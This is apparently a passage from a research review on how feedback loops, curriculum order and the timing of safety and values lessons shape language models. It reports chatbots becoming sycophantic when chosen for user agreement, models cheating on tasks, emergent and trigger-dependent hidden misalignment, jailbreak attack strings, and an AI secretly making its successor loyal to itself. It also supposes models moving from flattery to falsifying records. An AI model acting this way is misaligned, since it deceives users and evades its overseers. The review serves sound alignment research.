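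Some companies already limit the influence of users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chatbots behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed over about 20 months. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased how much people used the characters. Greater use is weak evidence that the characters were good for their users.

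### The cost of waiting

OpenAI's plan to emphasize long-term satisfaction fits the findings of Liang and colleagues, but an AI system learns poorly from delayed results alone. If someone stops using a chatbot three weeks after 200 exchanges, it is hard to tell which exchange led them to stop.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 aspects of what users would do next, over periods ranging from the next few messages to several days. Then they had Ash-like chatbots write several replies and choose the one with the best predictions. Predictions of whether the user would come back barely distinguished the replies. The median advantage of the chosen reply was 0.010, compared with 0.140 when they combined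 many signals. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return visits alone raised predicted retention by less than half as much as the combination did.

A late signal can also reward flattery. Zhu and colleagues preferred to choose replies using a combination of 26 signals, but choosing them only for how much users would agree with them achieved over 90% of the combination's gain in predicted retention. So a company that waited weeks to see which users came back could still end up with a sycophantic chatbot. Chatbots chosen for this kind of rapport drew shorter messages from simulated users. Signs of distress also fell, which the researchers interpreted as people saying less rather than feeling better. The combination avoided this pattern, and a model trained on it kept more real users over the long term.

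Return visits are only a stand-in for mental health. Zhu and colleagues used them because the chatbot records them automatically, while many users don't fill in questionnaires about their symptoms.

Coding agents have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work on longer tasks and get feedback from users less often, but they expect that feedback to be clearer because users will be judging finished work. Cursor added feedback on individual steps in a later version, Composer 2.5. One call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly changes the reward for the whole task. Cursor therefore inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

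### Finding faults sooner

Supporters of fast loops can accept this and reply that speed helps people notice and repair a bad signal. Jackson and colleagues make this argument about Composer. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, but with real programmers each trick "essentially becomes a bug report", because people trying to get work done complain when the model stops doing the work.

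The argument is strongest for faults that users dislike. A programmer notices when an edit never arrives, and Cursor can correct the reward and release another version the same day. If Cursor released versions twice a year, users might put up with the fault for months.

A fast loop can also go further wrong before anyone checks it. With a five-hour cycle, a fault that takes a week to notice could grow through about 33 rounds of training. As with stale feedback, the number of rounds matters less than how much the model changes, so a company could require a check after a set amount of change. Cursor runs its tests before every release, but tests can find only the faults they were designed to measure.

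Users' complaints are a poor safeguard against faults that users enjoy. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users, and the results favoured the update. The company reacted within days once the update had reached everyone. In the shopping study, the misleading chatbot's first ratings were as good as the honest one's. A company that retrained on those ratings every five hours would have had no complaints to act on. It would have needed to ask the same customers again after the television arrived.

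## Do the order and pace of lessons change what a model can do?

Teachers also choose which lessons come first and how quickly to move on to new ones. A careful order can speed up learning and sometimes improves the final result, mostly when training is short, the data are noisy or the model is small. Teaching subjects in separate blocks is more clearly risky, because a network can overwrite what it learned in an early block while it learns a later one.

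### Difficulty scores and pacing functions

A curriculum needs a difficulty score, which ranks the examples, and a pacing function, which sets how much of the ranking the learner can draw on at each point. The simplest pacing function opens the data at a constant rate:

$$g(t) = \min\left(1,\; g_0 + (1-g_0)\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Here $g(t)$ is the fraction of the data open after $t$ updates, $g_0$ is the fraction open at the start, and $T$ is the number of updates until all the data is open. If $g_0$ is 0.2, then after $T/4$ updates the open fraction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

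The program usually draws each batch at random from the open part of the data, so the network trains more often on easy examples. If training lasts exactly $T$ updates, the network trains on each example in the easiest fifth about twice as often as it would with all the data open, and on an example harder than 90% of the others only about an eighth as often. So a curriculum can change a model's abilities by changing how often it trains on each example, even if the order itself has no effect.

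### The dispute over starting small

Much of the interest in curricula for neural networks comes from a dispute about how children learn grammar. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Many sentences had clauses inside them, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" has to agree with "boys", not "dogs". When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on sentences it had practised. Sometimes it matched the main verb to a distant subject but got a neighbouring subject and verb wrong, as in "girl chase".

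Elman then taught the language in five stages. All 10,000 sentences in the first stage were simple, and each later stage replaced 2,500 simple sentences with complex ones. After five passes through each stage, the network predicted words well, including in new sentences.

Children don't get such a course, since they hear complicated sentences from birth, so Elman tried changing the learner instead. The network received the full language throughout, but at first the program wiped the network's memory after every three or four words, then lengthened that span with each stage. This worked as well as the staged sentences, although the first stage needed 12 passes instead of five. Elman suggested that a child's limited memory might be an advantage, because it filters out sentences that are too complicated to learn from.

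Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, couldn't reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences. They ran 240 trials on six similar languages, five of which had added rules about meaning, such as that only people can walk a dog. Half the networks started with simple sentences, and half trained from the start on a mixture in which 75% were complex. Those that started with the mixture did better overall, and starting simple wasn't better in any language. It was especially harmful in the language without rules about meaning, which was the most like Elman's.

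All the networks made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences, but those that started with simple sentences made only 11 of their passes on the final mixture, the kind of language they were tested on. Their disadvantage may come partly from less practice on it. Rohde and Plaut added extra passes at the end so that these networks could finish improving.

It is less clear why Elman's network failed on the full language when Rohde and Plaut's succeeded. Elman set the initial weights within 0.001 of zero, so earlier words had almost no influence on the network's first predictions. Rohde and Plaut allowed initial weights up to 1, and also used a different learning rate and measure of error. Elman had tried several settings without success, so any of these differences, or a combination, could be responsible.

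Rohde and Plaut argued that a network learns simple patterns before complex ones on its own, so a teacher doesn't have to arrange the lessons in that order. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they also questioned the assumption that children must be born with knowledge of grammar because nobody tells them which sentences are wrong. A learner that predicts each next word gets a correction whenever it guesses badly.

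Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) gave the idea its modern name in *Curriculum Learning* and proposed that a good order might bring a neural network to a solution sooner, or to a better one. The order could affect which solution the network reaches because its training error has many low points, and where training starts and which way it first moves can determine where it ends up. Bengio and colleagues found that a language model did better when its vocabulary grew in stages. But if a curriculum only saves time, a model trained in random order will eventually learn to do the same things.

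### When an easy start helps

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to settle conflicting results. They combined 180 pacing functions with three orders of examples: easy first, hard first and random. In the random version, the amount of data available for training still grew over time. If this version did as well as easy first, any benefit must come from the growing dataset and not from ranking the examples by difficulty.

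On two standard sets of small photographs, none of the orders clearly beat ordinary training. Many curricula scored above the average ordinary run, but chance would produce that in a search of this size. If 180 settings differ only by luck, the best will score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Wu and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training the same number of attempts and compared its best result with the best curriculum result.

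They also found a reason for the small effect. Networks of many designs learned the photographs in much the same order even when batches were random, and an easy-first curriculum left that order almost unchanged. A hard-first curriculum made networks learn hard photographs sooner, but the networks' final accuracy was about the same. This fits Rohde and Plaut's argument that networks start with simple patterns by themselves.

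The order mattered when Wu and colleagues shortened training, measured in updates rather than time. With 17,600 updates it made no difference, but with 1,760 the easy-first networks did better than ordinary ones, and with 352, about one pass through the photographs, their lead was larger. The random version also beat ordinary training at 352 updates, so part of the gain came from training repeatedly on a smaller set.

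Easy-first training also won by a large margin when the researchers gave 20% to 80% of the photographs wrong labels. At two of the four noise levels, the best pacing functions never included the mislabelled examples, so the curriculum worked as a filter.

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) helps explain why earlier results conflict. In its mathematical model, ordering helps when a small useful signal is hidden among many irrelevant features. With some settings, both easy-first and hard-first training beat random order. Hard-first training may help because the noise in hard examples always disrupts learning, so the network makes better use of the clean, easy examples when they come last. In this model, a win for hard-first training is a sign that the settings were poorly chosen.

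### Ordering what a language model reads

Language models usually read most of their text only once, so their pretraining is more like the short runs than the long ones. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, mostly with 0.5 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of web text. They ranked the text by six measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and how far a compression program could shrink it.

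In one study, sorting a fixed dataset from less to more varied vocabulary raised the model's best average score on eight benchmarks by 1.8% compared with shuffling the same data, and the model got there in 17.9% fewer updates. With most measures, sorting helped for about the first 4 billion tokens, and then the advantage shrank.

A model that peaks before the end of training has read only the easier part of the text, so it might have done well because it skipped the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the text that three successful models had read before their best scores and training new models on it. The new models beat ordinary ones but not the models that had read the same text in order, so both the selection and the order helped. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that order alone can improve a language model.

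The comparison of pacing functions is harder to interpret because the pacing also changed which text the models read. Zhang and colleagues found that quadratic pacing worked best for text ranked by length. They divided the text into ten levels of difficulty. Linear pacing drew a tenth of the tokens from each level, while quadratic pacing drew about a quarter from the hardest level and less than 1% from the easiest.

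Some of the advantage lasted when the researchers followed the vocabulary curriculum with 10 billion tokens of new, shuffled text. The model finished up to 3.5% ahead of one trained on shuffled text throughout. In a test that continued to 100 billion tokens, the lead was about 3.1%. This gives some support to the idea that a curriculum can lead to a better solution, though 100 billion tokens is still a short training run by current standards. The general pretraining of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model with 7 billion weights, used about 4.2 trillion.

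Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained smaller models for much longer. They used Pythia models, a family built for research, with between 14 million and 1 billion weights, and trained them on up to 300 billion tokens. The smallest model was trained on about 21,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for the typical model in Zhang and colleagues' study. The text was either in random order or ranked by how common its words were, how early people learn them, or how varied its verbs were. The 1-billion-weight model was trained using only the random and verb orders.

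To see whether order changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that divided training into five phases. The models with 14 million weights went through the same phases under every order but spent different amounts of time in them. They may still have learned different things, since one of the measurements was the overall size of the weights, and you can't tell from that whether a model learned grammar or computer code first.

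In the smaller models, random order made updates noisier. In models of up to 160 million weights, it also made the output layer depend on a few dominant patterns late in training, and the prediction error rose again. The sorted orders avoided most of this. At 410 million weights, the differences were small.

Order also affected particular skills. Ranking by verbs raised accuracy on one type of "wh-" question by about 9 points on average, though not for the model with 410 million weights. Ranking by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. When the researchers reversed the verb order for one small model, it lost much of its advantage.

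### Small datasets and large gains

The largest gains come from Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*. They trained models on about 10 million words, roughly the scale of a child's experience, and went through them up to ten times. Instead of judging difficulty as a person would, they first trained a model in random order and calculated each example's influence:

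$$\phi(z) = \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\nabla \ell(z')\right]$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the gradient for example $z$, scaled to a standard length, and the second factor is the average gradient for the other examples. The score is high when learning from $z$ also helps with typical text, and low when $z$ is unusual.

The best gain over random order was 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and 4.62 points for a small Llama model. In the RoBERTa run, the researchers discarded the least influential half of the examples in each pass and shuffled the rest, so the gain did not come from sorting. On the same data, RoBERTa gained 11.77 points from a simple handmade order that began with speech to children and ended with books.

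The Llama gain came from sorting, but neither rising nor falling influence was consistently better. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that sorting helped by putting similar examples in the same batch, and they concluded that the benefit probably came from training dynamics rather than any resemblance to childhood. Curricula that moved through the material once, as a school does, generally did worse than those that covered all of it in every pass. Each combination of model, data and order had only one run, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.

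### What a difficulty score really sorts

Web pages, conversations and computer programs differ in vocabulary and length, so sorting text by difficulty also sorts it by source. Elgaar and Amiri's frequency ranking put much of the code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. In Schoenegger and colleagues' best RoBERTa run, speech to children made up over 90% of the examples the model saw, up from about half. A fairer test of difficulty would sort text within each source and keep the mixture of sources constant.

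The score may also measure the wrong thing. *ZGCM-1* ranked text by the complexity of its vocabulary, which placed a program that builds a grid under complicated rules among the easiest pieces of code and two lines that load a file among the hardest. It therefore sorted only ordinary prose and mixed in code and mathematics at random. The table compares two 7-billion-weight models after 10 billion tokens, in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

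| Test material | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| ARC (science questions) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.05 | 1.08 |

The curriculum run scored higher in the two subjects the curriculum didn't sort and slightly lower on the general tests. But the developers had also removed garbled documents from that run and not from the other, and they warn that the code scores show only the direction of the difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of order alone. Human judgement may give better rankings. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (Toborek, Müller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people's intuitions about which language is difficult can guide pretraining.

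Order seems to matter less when developers teach reasoning to a pretrained model. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-first and random order on artificial logic problems, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With the same training budget, easy-first order had no consistent advantage in any model family tested. But the Snake players described earlier benefited when their game sped up gradually, so the result may not apply to every skill.

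### Blocks, mixing and forgetting

Teaching a network one subject at a time, instead of mixing subjects, can make it forget the earlier ones. The network stores everything it learns in the same weights, and each update reduces the error only on the current batch. If the batch contains nothing from an earlier subject, nothing stops the update from damaging what the network learned about that subject. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

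A model with two weights, both starting at 0, is enough to produce this effect. Its answer to question A is $w_1 + w_2$ and should be 2. Its answer to question B is $w_2$ and should be 0. Each lesson covers one question and changes the weights by the smallest amount that makes the answer to that question right.

| Lesson | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
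| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |

If the teacher gives ten lessons on A and then ten on B, the model's answer to A ends at 1, which means it has lost half of that skill. If the teacher alternates the same 20 lessons, the answer to A ends at 1.998 and the answer to B is still right. The model was able to hold both skills, but it needed lessons on A to continue during the lessons on B to reach weights that suit both.

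Even a few reminders of earlier lessons may be enough, and developers often include them. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026), models learned from sentences of three words, then four, and so on up to eight. Each stage included 5% of the data from every earlier stage, so a quarter of the last stage was old material. The developers of ZGCM-1 also kept short documents in the training data when they moved on to long ones. In fine-tuning, they compared teaching general skills before tool use with mixing the two throughout, and chose the mixture.

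Networks may also forget less as they gain experience. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that networks learning one visual task after another "naturally learn to learn and forget to forget". Its main results looked similar under several other training schedules.

Unlike ordinary networks, people can learn better when lessons come in blocks. In 2018, Timo Flesch and colleagues had volunteers learn by trial and error to sort pictures of trees by two rules, one about leaves and one about branches. Volunteers who practised one rule in a long block before the other did better on a later test that mixed the rules than those who had switched between them. Ordinary networks forgot the first rule when they learned in blocks, though they forgot less if they had first learned, without any rules, how the pictures varied. Flesch and colleagues thought blocks helped people keep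 the rules separate in their minds. A schedule that suits a child may therefore be a poor one for a network.

People remember facts longer if they space out their reviews, but a network's weights don't decay with time, so a gap between reviews matters only if other lessons fill it. In 2017, Hadi Amiri and colleagues built a schedule that waited longer before repeating an example as the network got better at it, measuring the wait in passes through the data rather than hours. Each pass used about a third to a half of the examples, and training finished several times faster than usual without losing accuracy. Most of the saving came from not repeating examples the network had already learned.

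### A slower curriculum or a slower clock

The hypothetical company from earlier makes 20,000 updates in 100 days. Suppose it uses the linear pacing function with $g_0 = 0.2$ and opens all its data by update $T = 5{,}000$. After 2,500 updates, 60% of the data is open. If the company doubles $T$ to 10,000, only 40% is open at that point, and the policy spends more updates on easy material. If the company keeps $T$ at 5,000 but uses chips that are half as fast, 60% is still open after 2,500 updates, because the pacing function depends on the number of updates and not on how long they take.

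Doubling $T$ also cuts practice on the hardest tenth of the examples by about 30%, because the run still ends after 20,000 updates, so comparing the two paces would be unfair. The company could make up the difference by adding updates at the end, but the model would then get more training in total. Zhang and colleagues, and Elgaar and Amiri, avoided this problem by sorting a dataset and going through it once, so that the model trained on each example exactly once.

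Chip speed does affect the lessons if the company schedules its curriculum by date. If new material starts every Monday, a policy trained on chips half as fast will get half as many updates at each stage before moving on. The company could prevent this by starting each new stage after a fixed number of updates, or only once tests show that the policy has learned the current one. Elman did something similar in 1993, extending the first stage to 12 passes because the network with the short memory needed that many to reach a comparable standard on simple sentences.

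## Does the timing of lessons about values change a model's values?

Moving the same lessons earlier or later can change a model's priorities as well as its abilities. In the best-controlled experiment below, a model trained on comments about right and wrong throughout pretraining made different choices in moral dilemmas than one trained on the same comments only near the end. But models learned to refuse harmful requests at least as well from late lessons, and in another experiment, starting partway through pretraining often worked best.

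### Starting safety lessons partway through

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. One model's training data included safety material from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

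The safety material took three forms:

- An AI model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger.
- The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons.
- A special warning tag appeared at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to expect the tag near such content.

The warning tag allows a cautious method of generating text called SafeBeam. Normally the program picks each token at random from the ten or so most probable. With SafeBeam, it keeps ten possible continuations going and drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag.

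Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after ordinary instruction training, and after further training on school mathematics. Training on mathematics can weaken a model's safety habits even though the material contains nothing harmful. They also attacked the models with strings of characters that a program had optimized to make them comply.

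| Test | Best start with ordinary writing | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary writing, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four after pretraining. This fits earlier evidence that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to recognize it.

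Sam and colleagues suggest that safety lessons may go deeper once a model has a general grasp of language, while very early ones may produce only shallow rules. But SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the warning tag, and a model that sees the tags early gets more practice at predicting them. They support this with the finding that a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text most easily from the internal activity of models that had seen the tags from the start.

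Starting early didn't reduce ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2% for the model that started at once, 36.7% for the one that started at 20%, 35.6% for the one that started at 60% and 36.1% for the one trained only on safe text.

However, the models that started later also got less safety material. At the 20% mark, 480 billion tokens of training remained, and at the 60% mark only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That rules out the idea that more is always better, but there could still be a best amount, with worse results on either side. To separate the effect of timing from that of amount, they could train another model that gets the material from the start, at 40% of the usual density. It would then receive as much in total as the model that started at 60%.

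The differences between neighbouring start times may also be partly due to chance. The error ranges for ordinary writing come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns its behaviour from the text about AI in its training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. For some of the models, about 1% of the text was invented news articles, textbook chapters, film plots and similar documents about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in another.

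The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any chat training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
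| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Much of the difference remained after all four models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

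Tice and colleagues then varied the timing. They trained one model on documents about well-behaved AI throughout, about 5.5 billion tokens in all. Another got 0.5 billion tokens of these documents during midtraining, and a third got the same 0.5 billion in a short extra stage at the end. Before chat training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model's choices. After chat training, the model trained on them throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, and the one trained on them at the end did so 15.2% of the time.

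An early start with 11 times as many lessons therefore gained only two percentage points. With one training run per setting, that gap could be due to chance. The average score on seven ability tests also fell more for the model that read the documents throughout (from 0.49 to 0.45) than for each of the late versions (from 0.49 to 0.47).

These questions are a limited test of values. A model can score well by learning how AI assistants behave in stories, and a high score doesn't show that the model would behave the same way during a long task with real consequences.

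### The same comments, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) put the idea of raising a model from its first token into practice and kept the number of lessons equal. An AI model read about 51 million documents, a tenth of the training text, and wrote a first-person comment at a random point in each. It based the comments on a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant to follow. Half of the chosen text was harmful. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

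One model trained on documents with the comments throughout pretraining. Another trained on the same documents without comments, then on all the comments during midtraining. Midtraining included the documents again as context but counted only errors in predicting the comments, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens. Both then had the same chat training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expressed the values in the constitution.

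The researchers tested the models on questions about the constitution, on attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone faked the results of a trial for a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The table shows how much better the early model did than the late one.

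| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| Resisting tricks | No advantage | No advantage |

Judging by their choices, the larger early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and models that had never read the comments ranked learning and creativity highest. In the dilemmas, the late model made risky choices about as often as a model that had read no comments.

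This is the strongest evidence here that timing can change values, because the late model had just as many lessons as the early one. But the late model's lessons were packed together and came while the learning rate was falling, so each update changed the weights less. The early model kept training on comments as pretraining went on. The experiment therefore shows that lessons spread throughout pretraining can work better than lessons packed into its last stage, but not that the first lessons mattered most.

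The benefit of the early lessons also depended on suitable chat training. When Minder and colleagues used conversations with ordinary answers, much of the benefit in the dilemmas disappeared. In another test, they removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution. On average, the early model still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after the full chat training, while a model trained without comments never cited it. So some of what the assistant expressed came from pretraining alone.

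The comments reduced the models' abilities only slightly. The researchers saw a small drop in the larger models that received comments during midtraining, but they think it may be due to chance.

Late lessons worked almost as well as early ones for Tice and colleagues but did not improve results on the dilemmas here. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' stories described an AI in situations much like those in the test, while the comments here were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to work out how their principles applied to the dilemmas. Late lessons may be enough to teach a behaviour they describe directly, while broader priorities may need practice in many contexts. The late model also resisted tricks successfully, which fits this explanation because its chat training included refusals. But the two teams used different models, texts and tests, so this is only a guess.

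### What further training wears away

Companies and their customers often train a finished model on something new, which may undo lessons about values. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models' compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%. Teaching values early gave no clear protection against this. The chemistry training also weakened the models' performance on the constitution and the dilemmas, but the models taught values early still did better on these than the others.

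Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training data brought compliance back to about 2% and restored most of what else had been lost. Repeating a small number of safety examples helped refusals far more than starting safety training early did.

The researchers found a similar split when they blocked the internal activity that produces refusals. All the models became easy to trick, but the early ones still did best on the constitution and the dilemmas. A model's refusals and its priorities can evidently vary separately, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

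In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found that early lessons lasted longer, though their comparison is less even. To teach one model to check its own writing, they inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after about every 100 words of its pretraining text, and continued this in chat training. A second model saw the verdicts only in chat training. The first model recognized 91% of unsafe answers and the second 80%. When the researchers fine-tuned both on harmful answers, the second model soon lost the habit of checking, while the first kept it longer.

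The early model was trained on everything the late one was, plus 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, so the extra training may explain the whole difference. Its resistance also depended on the company mixing a few dozen of its own examples into the attacker's data and beginning each answer with a marker that prompted a verdict. Without these safeguards, harmful compliance after the attack rose from 7% to 79.5%.

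### Is there a critical period?

Minder and colleagues suggest that timing effects like theirs might resemble critical periods in vision. A critical period is a stretch of early development when an experience has a lasting effect that it can't have later.

So far the resemblance is loose. To establish a critical period for values, researchers would have to show that lessons given only at the beginning have a lasting effect, and that the same lessons fail later because of their timing. None of these teams gave a model early lessons about values and then stopped. The stories about well-behaved AI worked well at the very end of training, so they had not come too late. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, models often did best when the lessons started after 120 or 360 billion tokens, not at the beginning.

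The cause would also be different. An animal grows older whether or not anyone teaches it, but a model's weights stay the same between updates, so if a window closes in a model, training must be the cause. Perhaps the model has already built its habits around other material, or the learning rate has become too low to change them. Unlike with an animal, developers can raise the learning rate again or return to a copy saved before the window closed.

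A direct test would put the same comments in the first, middle or last tenth of pretraining, keep the learning rate constant, and end every run with the same ordinary text. If the models trained on the comments earliest retained the values best, despite having gone the longest since that training, the comparison with animals would be much stronger.

### Mixing good examples with bad ones

Spacing matters differently when some of the lessons are bad. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because a narrow bad lesson produces broad bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining a model on text about well-behaved AI did not prevent it.

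Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether mixing good examples into the bad ones would reduce misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about one subject, plus about 270 ordinary helpful answers (5% more). They chose the helpful answers at random in one version, and in another they chose answers, excluding refusals, to which a well-behaved model assigned high probability and badly behaved models assigned low probability. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions.

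| Subject of the bad answers | Nothing added | Random good examples | Chosen good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The chosen good examples stopped the bad answers from spreading to other subjects, but the models still gave bad answers in the subject they had trained on. In medicine, the rate was 52% with or without the examples.

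Kaczér and colleagues varied the share of good examples from 1% to 50% and found that a larger share always reduced misalignment on general questions. But they spread the examples evenly in every run, so they tested the amount and choice of examples and not their spacing. The same 270 examples might work less well in a block at the start, or better in a block at the end.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing ordinary data with harmful data in training can hide misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same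 questions 22.3% of the time.

The researchers found a similar effect when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which every fish recipe contained poison and all the other recipes were safe. The model gave harmless suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned to behave badly in contexts related to fish, so a test that never mentioned fish would have missed the problem.

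Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding instruction. Both figures are far below the 22.3% found with mixed training, so it may be better to end with good examples than to mix them in. But the two experiments used different amounts of good and bad material, and a fair comparison would have to use the same examples in both arrangements.

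Bad lessons could also get gradually worse. A model might learn to flatter users, then to tick off tasks it hasn't done, and finally to falsify records. This sequence could plausibly lead to more widespread bad behavior than any one of its lessons would, because each step makes the next one a smaller change. None of these experiments arranged bad examples from mild to serious. A test would need a second model trained on the same examples in random order. Otherwise, a bad result might come from the worst examples rather than the gradual progression.

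### When opinions shift in chat training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during chat training. At many points in training, they asked four Llama and Qwen models the same 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early in fine-tuning. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, the share of neutral answers rose by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to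 avoid taking sides.

Preference training came next and usually changed opinions less, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

The researchers found that preference training on the standard dataset did little to change the model's opinions because the winning and losing answers usually expressed much the same ones. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, preference training did change the model's opinions, by an amount that depended on the method, so the earlier lessons hadn't fixed them. The researchers didn't swap the order of the stages, so their results show when the opinions moved but not whether they would have moved less at another time.

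A model's stance on immigration is also a weak measure of its values. A model that copies GPT-3.5's tendency to stay neutral may have learned little more than a style of answering.

### Earlier lessons, or just more of them?

Models that start lessons early can get more of them, which may well explain the results of Li and colleagues. It doesn't explain those of Minder and colleagues, who gave their early and late models the same number of lessons. They also tried to make up for a late start by raising the share of safety examples in chat training from 10% to 60%. This had little effect on results on the dilemmas or on questions about the constitution, and the early models stayed ahead.

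Research on ordinary knowledge supports them. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a fixed amount of text about music, split in different proportions between general pretraining and a later stage devoted to music. Then they trained the models on chemistry. Models that got more of the music text in pretraining predicted music worse before the chemistry training but better after it. Every model trained on the music text exactly once, so the difference must have come from when and how the text was mixed in.

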